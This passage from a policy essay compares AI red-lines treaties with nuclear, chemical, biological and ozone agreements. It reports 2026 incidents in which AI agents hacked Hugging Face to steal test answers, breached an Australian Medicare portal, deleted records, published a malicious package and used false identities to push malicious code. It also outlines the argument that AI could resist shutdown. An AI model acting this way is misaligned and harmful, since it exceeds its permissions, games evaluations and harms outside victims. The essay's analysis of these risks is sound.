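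India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats argued during the negotiations that the treaty should limit the nuclear powers' own weapons, not just commit them to discussing limits. The cut-off date added to the grievance, because only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could join and keep their weapons. India's neighbour China qualified with a 1964 test, although it did not join until 1992. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

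The nuclear powers and other exporters kept the promise to share peaceful technology for power stations, but much less so for nuclear fuel. Japan, Canada and South Korea built large nuclear industries without having the bomb, and South Korea now exports reactors. But the main exporters restrict sales of equipment for enriching uranium, because the same machines can make material for weapons. They began to coordinate these controls after India's test, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2008 the group exempted India at American urging, although India was still outside the treaty. This allowed India, a strategic partner of the United States, to take part in nuclear trade while keeping its bombs. Treaty members that had renounced the bomb received no comparable concession.

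The five have a worse record on disarmament. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that nine states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian. The total is more than 80 per cent below its peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But most of the reduction came from deals between Washington and Moscow, and none of the five has given up its arsenal. The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

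Members meet about every five years to review the NPT. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). At the May 2026 conference, negotiators dropped from the draft a direct call for talks to replace New START, but still could not agree on the rest. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran objected, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) finds members still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

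The NPT froze the list of lawful nuclear powers, and this mattered for some countries. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a weapon before they stopped, and West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one. Most other members could not have built a bomb anyway, and they became safer because their neighbours renounced the bomb too. The treaty did not freeze economic rankings, since Japan and West Germany overtook Britain and France without nuclear weapons.

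### Equal bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each bind all their members equally. The biological convention gave members that already had such weapons nine months to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. The chemical convention makes owners pay for destroying their stocks. The countries that were ahead therefore gave up the most. Russia and the United States had by far the largest declared chemical stockpiles, and they spent decades and many billions of dollars destroying them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

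Although the treaties' wording was the same for every country, their effects were not entirely equal. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined the biological weapons convention, which has no inspectors. A country with nuclear weapons can also renounce nerve gas more easily than one without them. Egypt has stayed out of the chemical weapons convention, citing Israel's nuclear arsenal. A ban on AI hacking agents could be similarly uneven, because a country with thousands of skilled human hackers would lose less than one that had none and hoped to use software instead.

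Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention commit members to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering one another's economic development. Many developing countries say that the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of mostly rich countries, breaks this commitment. The group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of dual-use goods that need an export licence, such as ingredients for both pesticides and nerve agents, or fermenters that can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

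Iran, Cuba and others have argued that countries in the conventions have already renounced the weapons and accepted legal duties, so a private club should not judge them again. The group's members answer that both conventions oblige them not to help anyone make weapons, and that they refuse few export licences. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls block little trade, because some buyers don't apply if they expect a refusal. India, once a leading critic, joined the group in 2018.

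### More time and money for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol treated latecomers more generously than leaders. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person could delay the first controls by ten years. It could increase its use in the meantime, as long as it stayed below that level. Later schedules followed the same pattern. Most rich countries must cut hydrofluorocarbons by 85 per cent by 2036, while most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent.

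Rich members also had to pay. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires a fund that covers "all agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying, on top of other aid. Under *Article 10A*, members must take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions". Article 5 gives these promises some force because it states that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on them. A country that can't comply because money or technology has not arrived may notify the other members, who cannot start proceedings against it until they have considered the case.

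The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93. Its budget then stayed between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period through 2023, so inflation steadily reduced its value. The budget rose to $965 million for 2024–26. The budgets add up to about $6.2 billion over 36 years, but this total overstates what donors paid because a new budget can include unspent money from an earlier one.

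In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The protocol's expert panel had estimated that $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion was needed, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. The agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate.

Developing countries share control of the fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* describes a board with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls equal voting power for developing countries "an almost revolutionary precedent".

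Only 24 countries, most of them rich, signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* attributes its later, almost universal membership to trade measures combined with transfers of money and technology. Indian manufacturers complained in the 1990s that owners of patents on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals charged too much or refused to license them. Still, the protocol did not keep latecomers out of the industry, and China is now the largest producer of hydrofluorocarbons, one group of those substitutes.

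### When a prohibition freezes an advantage

A prohibition can freeze the leading powers' advantage by letting them keep what it denies to others. This happens only if they have already crossed the line and are allowed to stay there, as under grandfathering, and if what they keep gives them lasting power.

A ban that binds everyone can still freeze the leading powers' advantage if they try to prevent violations by denying others related technology that has lawful uses.

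| Treaty | Do some members keep what others may not have? | Does the forbidden thing bring lasting power? | Does enforcement deny neighbouring technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes, five states | Yes | Partly, since exporters sell reactors but restrict enrichment |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No, except through secret violations | Little, because the weapons are hard to control | To some extent, through export licences |
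| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Some, for states without nuclear weapons | To some extent, through export licences |
| Montreal Protocol | Only for a time, and the exception favours latecomers | No | Not by design, though patents made substitutes expensive |

Grandfathering existing models would matter a great deal in AI because leads are normally short. Open-weight models took just over eight months to pass GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index. A treaty that let OpenAI keep GPT-5 but barred everyone else from matching it would have made that lead permanent. Announcing the cut-off date for existing models in advance would also give developers a reason to rush dangerous systems through before it.

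Only some red lines forbid systems that could bring lasting power. A hacking agent or automated research could keep its owner ahead in other fields. A system that nobody can shut down would not give its owner that advantage. Grandfathering existing systems would therefore help the leading powers most under the red lines on cyberattacks and self-improvement.

AI red lines are more likely to freeze the leading powers' advantage through enforcement, because advanced chips have far more uses than fermenters do. A country that lost its supply of chips would lose translation, medical software and weather forecasting along with the forbidden system. The United States already restricts chip exports without a treaty. A red-lines treaty could make such controls look more legitimate or could limit them, for instance by entitling every member that passes inspection to buy chips.

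### Where the threshold falls

An invented example shows which countries a capability threshold binds. Country A's model scores 100 on some dangerous ability, country B's scores 80, and the model of country C, a latecomer, scores 40. Each improves by 10 points a year. Without a treaty, A would still be 60 points ahead of C after ten years.

The table shows the gap between A and C after ten years under three kinds of treaty. The first applies the same limit to every country. The second lets countries keep their existing models but not build better ones. The third lets a country go past the threshold if foreign experts approve its safeguards, and in the table, only A is assumed to ever get approval.

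| Threshold | Already past it | Same limit for all | Existing models stay lawful | Only A gets approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, above every model | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 90, between A and B | A | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 70, below A and B | A and B | 0 | 30 | 130 |

An equal limit eventually closes the gap wherever the threshold is set, because A has to stop there and C can continue until it reaches the same point. All three countries lose whatever lies beyond it. If the threshold is above every existing model, there are no models to exempt, so latecomers have a reason to want a treaty before anyone crosses it.

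Conditional approval sounds fairer than grandfathering but is much worse for C, because A keeps improving while C stands still. It's also closer to what many people propose, which is to allow dangerous capabilities under adequate safeguards. This result assumes that C never gets approval. If C's experts could pass the same test with affordable help, the gap would be no larger than without a treaty.

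Grandfathering does not always leave a latecomer further behind than it would otherwise be. Let G be the gap between A and C at the start, K the part of A's score above the threshold that A keeps, and c the number of points by which C would catch up each year without a treaty. The treaty leaves C further behind only after

(G − K) / c

years. If the threshold is 90 and C would catch up by 5 points a year, that takes (60 − 10) / 5, or 10 years. If C would never have caught up, even the unfair treaty narrows the gap, though C is still barred from building anything better. Grandfathering therefore does the most harm to countries that are gaining on the leaders quickly, such as China, and the least to countries with no prospect of a frontier model.

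All current systems would probably fall short of a self-improvement red line set at OpenAI's own threshold. The best closed models probably already cross the IDAIS cyber line, since OpenAI has rated one of its models Critical for hacking, but most other models probably do not. If regulators applied the cyber line equally today, American companies would have to give up the most.

### What fairer terms would cost the leaders

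Equal application would mean that the leaders gave up any system past the line and admitted inspectors, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do. They would lose little by giving up systems that can self-replicate, but a lot by giving up those that can hack or automate research. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets or how to steal a model. The convention lets a country cover equipment and papers unrelated to an inspection, but AI laboratories would find this harder because the evidence of a violation could be in the same code as the secrets.

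Shared access would let members use advanced models that they are forbidden or unable to build. Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. The price could follow Article V of the NPT, which promised non-nuclear members the use of nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as excavation, at a charge that excluded research and development. That promise was never put into practice, but the same rule would let latecomers use AI for little more than the cost of running it. The leading powers would give up profit and some political leverage, but they could still cut off the service.

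Companies could share money as well. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Firms could easily accept this now because they would owe nothing until they made such profits, but for the same reason the clause wouldn't help a country that needs to pay for inspectors next year.

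A capacity fund like the one Guterres wants could pay out sooner. The ozone fund's budget for 2024–26 is about $322 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the half a trillion dollars that he said private investors had spent on AI infrastructure in a year. But the cost of an AI fund would depend on what it had to cover. If 140 countries each needed a testing laboratory that cost $5 million a year, the bill would be $700 million a year, while ten shared regional laboratories at $30 million each would cost $300 million. If the fund covered only incremental costs, it would pay for these laboratories but not for data centres, which poorer countries lack for reasons unrelated to any ban.

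Giving latecomers a vote in drafting would cost the leading powers almost no money, but they could no longer write the rules alone. If a text needed a majority in each group, as decisions of the ozone fund do, the leading powers could still block one they disliked. The latecomers could too, which might delay an urgent ban. Consensus is slower still because a dispute between two members can block an agreement, as the NPT's review conferences show.

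Latecomers could also ask for a clause like the one in Article 5 that links compliance to money and technology. The NPT has no such clause, so when the five nuclear powers failed to disarm, the non-nuclear members could be released from their own promise only by leaving the treaty. In an AI treaty, the clause would suit duties such as maintaining inspectors and laboratories, but it would be a poor fit for the prohibition itself, as would a ten-year grace period. CFCs damaged the ozone layer gradually, so small users could safely stop later than large ones, but a single self-replicating system could do its damage from any country that was still exempt.

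## Whether latecomer states share the risk of losing control of AI

A ban without exempt countries makes sense only if an AI system that escapes control in one country can harm others. The reply that all states share this risk combines a factual claim, that the harm would cross borders, with a political one, that every state has the same interest in a prohibition. Even if the harm would cross borders, states' interests could differ, because only the states developing the AI may profit from taking the risk.

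### The victims of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content the agents saw was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software.

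The agents also used four accounts on four other services: one as a relay, one to store data, and two only to read their contents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

Both companies are American, so the direct damage mostly stayed in one country. But people all over the world download models from Hugging Face. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed the news on 21 July in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). If the agents had tampered with a popular model, Thai users could have installed it like anyone else.

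A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had harmed a foreign government directly. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, it failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Australia is rich but has no frontier developer, which makes it a latecomer state.

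OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling Australia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company has since become faster, telling the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

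Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. A ministry with fewer security staff than Australia's would be even less likely to notice an intruder. The lack of well-known victims in poorer countries is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

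Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed four incidents between July and September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes them:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
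- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

In all four cases, Anthropic had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test that the firm Irregular ran, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*.

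An AI incident can also start in a country that did not build the model. The UK AI Security Institute tested American models in July and found unauthorized actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale. Investigators found no resulting harm.

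Private users of imported agents can cause trouble too. An Australian reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place.

### Why these cases fall short of catastrophe

The incidents show that people who had no part in building or testing an AI system can suffer when it misbehaves, but not that the damage would be large. The worst known harm is the deletion of one business's records. By comparison, a cyberattack on the Australian prescription service MediSecure, disclosed in 2024, exposed information on about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

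The agents also had narrow aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Once it had the test answers, it had no further use for the company. People were able to stop it, but this would have been harder if it had been trying to keep running and had copied itself to machines its owners could not find.

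Experts disagree about whether to call this loss of control. Stuart Russell says loss of control is already happening, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI rapidly becoming too capable for people to control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He suspects that companies play up such incidents to advertise their systems' abilities. The two views are compatible, because Russell describes a temporary loss of control and Thickstun a lasting one.

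The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face attack in its first brief. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: the agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them.

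Training can teach an AI agent to seek a high score by means its developers would reject. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argues that such mechanisms could do more damage in more capable agents, which are better at finding loopholes and hiding what they did. According to its summary, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel adds that failures can cross national borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

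Bengio had already pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents in February, when he presented the separate International AI Safety Report 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that he also acknowledged deep uncertainty about the risks. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has shown that a catastrophe is likely. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), the panel said only that nobody could guarantee that AI would not cause one.

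Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's negligence as a technical mystery and overlooks corporate liability. The criticism is a little unfair, since the panel's press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it matters for red lines because, if carelessness was the main cause, stricter rules on how companies isolate their tests could prevent most repeats without banning any capability.

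Liability would help foreign victims less than domestic ones, because foreign victims might have to sue an American company in an American court. They would also have to know about the breach first. American agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents in October, but Eurasia Review notes that there is still no common international record of them. A duty to report incidents would give latecomers information they now lack, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty.

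### What poorer countries stand to lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that advanced AI is a problem for latecomers too. They use "Global South" for more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore. They describe six dangers: AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make wars deadlier, help dictators stay in power, manipulate people on a new scale, deepen the dominance of Western culture and cause mass death by accident.

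The argument that AI could cause mass death starts with how systems are trained. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward behaviour that looks right, and human judges sometimes reward the wrong thing. A very capable system could learn a goal that conflicts with people's welfare. It might then resist shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it reach almost any goal. Abungu and colleagues add that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology.

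They doubt that national rules could keep the danger out. If a government blocked a foreign AI service, people would still reach it through virtual private networks, as happens even in China. The government couldn't easily slow the system down either, since the data centres might be abroad. In 2024 they knew of no regulator in these countries that had investigated domestic use of AI. They therefore want governments to form coalitions and pressure AI companies and Western states while the systems are still under development.

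This is a strong argument for taking part in international rules, but it only partly supports red lines. Abungu and colleagues tie most of the dangers they describe to a particular weakness, such as frequent armed conflict or weak courts. They don't tie mass death to any such weakness, and it would threaten rich countries too. A ban on self-replicating systems also wouldn't protect a call-centre worker from losing their job to a lawful system. The campaign's red lines against using AI for mass surveillance and manipulation would address two of the other dangers more directly.

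A poor country might also be less exposed to some kinds of harm. An agent that spreads through computer networks can disrupt less where most people are offline, and Africa has only 2 per cent of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*. But this protection shrinks as a country digitises, and one successful attack could stop a country's trade if most people there pay through a single mobile-money company. Being offline also does not protect people from an engineered virus.

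Latecomer states would probably also find it harder to recover. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found meaningful activity on AI safety in only a handful of African states and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. The same damage would also be a heavier burden on a small economy. A loss of $5 billion is less than 0.02 per cent of annual income for a country that earns $30 trillion a year, but a quarter for one that earns $20 billion.

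Governments with little money may still have more urgent uses for it than preventing an uncertain catastrophe. The organisers of a Brookings webinar (2025) complained that discussion of AI safety often favours Western perspectives and technical risks over broader harm to society. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* summarises another webinar, whose participants said that for Africa, AI safety also includes democracy, human rights and the environment.

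On the other side of the argument, participants in the second webinar also discussed work by Mino Health AI Labs on how someone could use an AI system trained on biological data to design new, highly toxic agents. A country without a frontier laboratory can therefore face a domestic weapons risk.

Latecomers seem to share the risk, but unevenly. They are about as exposed as everyone else to a pandemic or an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their exposure to computer failures depends on how they have digitised, and they would generally have fewer means to repair the damage.

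### Equal exposure and opposite interests

Suppose, to give the shared-exposure reply its best chance, that every state is equally exposed. A state gains from a prohibition if

rH > B,

where rH, as in the inequality for the American case, is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe times its cost to that state. B is everything the state gives up by accepting the ban, including any advantage over rivals.

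In this invented example, the catastrophe would cost each state twice its annual income, and a treaty would lower the chance of it over ten years from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. That reduction of 3 percentage points is worth 6 per cent of a year's income to each state (3 per cent of twice its annual income).

There are three kinds of state: a leader, an ambitious follower that hopes to overtake it, and an importer that buys AI from others. The leader and the follower would each give up products and research worth 5 per cent of a year's income. Whichever of them ends up ahead without a treaty also gains 10 per cent, and the other loses 10 per cent. For a state that puts its own chance of winning at p,

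B = 5 + 10p − 10(1 − p).

The leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so its B is 13. The follower, also optimistic, puts its chance at 60 per cent, so its B is 7. The importer can't win and doesn't mind who does. It gives up only 1 per cent, from some services arriving later or costing more.

The table compares an equal ban, which leaves no state ahead, with an unequal treaty that lets the leader keep its advantage permanently. All figures are percentages of the state's own annual income. Under the unequal treaty, the leader is certain to gain 10 per cent and the follower is certain to lose 10 per cent.

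| State | Gain from safety | Gives up under an equal ban | Result | Gives up if the leader keeps its advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6 | 13 | −7 | 3 | +3 |
| Ambitious follower | 6 | 7 | −1 | 17 | −11 |
| Importer | 6 | 1 | +5 | 1 | +5 |

All three states face the same danger, but only the importer gains from an equal ban. The unequal treaty suits the leader and is far worse for the follower. The political half of the shared-exposure reply therefore fails as a general rule. The example also shows why one latecomer can sincerely raise the entrenchment objection even though it is irrelevant to another, since the importer does equally well under both treaties.

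The importer gains from the treaty only if the red lines are narrow. If a strict standard of proof took much of today's AI off the market, the importer might give up 10 per cent instead of 1 and would lose from the treaty.

Compliance costs could also lead a very small state to oppose a red line. For a country with an annual income of $2 billion, a testing laboratory at $5 million a year for ten years would cost a total of 2.5 per cent of one year's income. If that country were only half as exposed to the risk as other countries, it would gain 3 per cent from the added safety but give up 3.5 per cent. A shared regional laboratory would solve the problem.

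Side payments can win over the follower much more easily than they can win over the leader. Suppose the leader earns $20 trillion a year and the follower $4 trillion. Under the unequal treaty, the leader gains $600 billion and the follower loses $440 billion, so the leader could compensate the follower in full and still gain. That compensation would be over 400 times the ozone fund's budget for 2024–26, which suggests that existing funds are far too small to buy out a serious competitor. Shared access to the leader's models could replace some of the cash.

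Under an equal ban, the leader loses $1.4 trillion. An importer that earns $400 billion a year gains $20 billion, so compensating the leader would take the entire gain of 70 such importers. Poorer countries are unlikely to pay the richest one to stop doing something dangerous, and each would prefer the others to pay.

**Uncertainty about who will lead.** The leader and the follower in the example can't both be right about their chances of winning, which add up to 150 per cent. If each accepted that it had an even chance, the possible gain and loss from the race would cancel out. Each would then give up 5 per cent under an equal ban, less than the 6 per cent it gains in safety, so both would sign. A follower that put its chances at 10 per cent would gain 3 per cent from an equal ban before counting safety, so it would want the ban even if there were no danger.

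This is a reason to negotiate early, before any state feels sure of winning. It also suggests that Trump's boast of being ahead of China "by a lot" makes the United States less likely to sign. The example is harder to apply to China, because its willingness to sign would depend on whether its leaders privately expect to catch up.

Under an equal ban, the importer gains if the treaty lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. The follower gains only if the chance falls by more than 3.5 points, and the leader only if it falls by more than 6.5. In the example, the chance of catastrophe starts at 5 per cent, so the leader would lose even if the treaty removed the risk entirely.

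The result changes if the catastrophe would cost thirty years of income instead of two, because the leader then gains once the treaty removes 0.44 percentage points of risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has said he thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade is over 10 per cent. A government that agreed with him would want a ban that removed even a twentieth of that danger, whatever the ban did to its lead. The shared-exposure reply is therefore more persuasive about human extinction than about incidents like those of 2026, even though the evidence for such incidents is stronger.

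The model does not account for who can produce the added safety. The importers have the most to gain from an equal ban, but a treaty among importers alone would remove almost no risk, because none of them trains the dangerous systems. They can still refuse to buy those systems. Finland and Norway, two rich countries without frontier developers, led the September call by 22 countries for mandatory testing, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Hindustan Times reports that the declaration also calls for a legal ban on selling models that fail safety and control tests. If enough large markets kept such a rule, a leader that rejected the treaty would lose sales, which would make joining relatively more attractive. But a closed market gives a company no reason to stop using a dangerous model inside its own laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke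 into Hugging Face and Medicare were being tested at the company, not sold in those markets.
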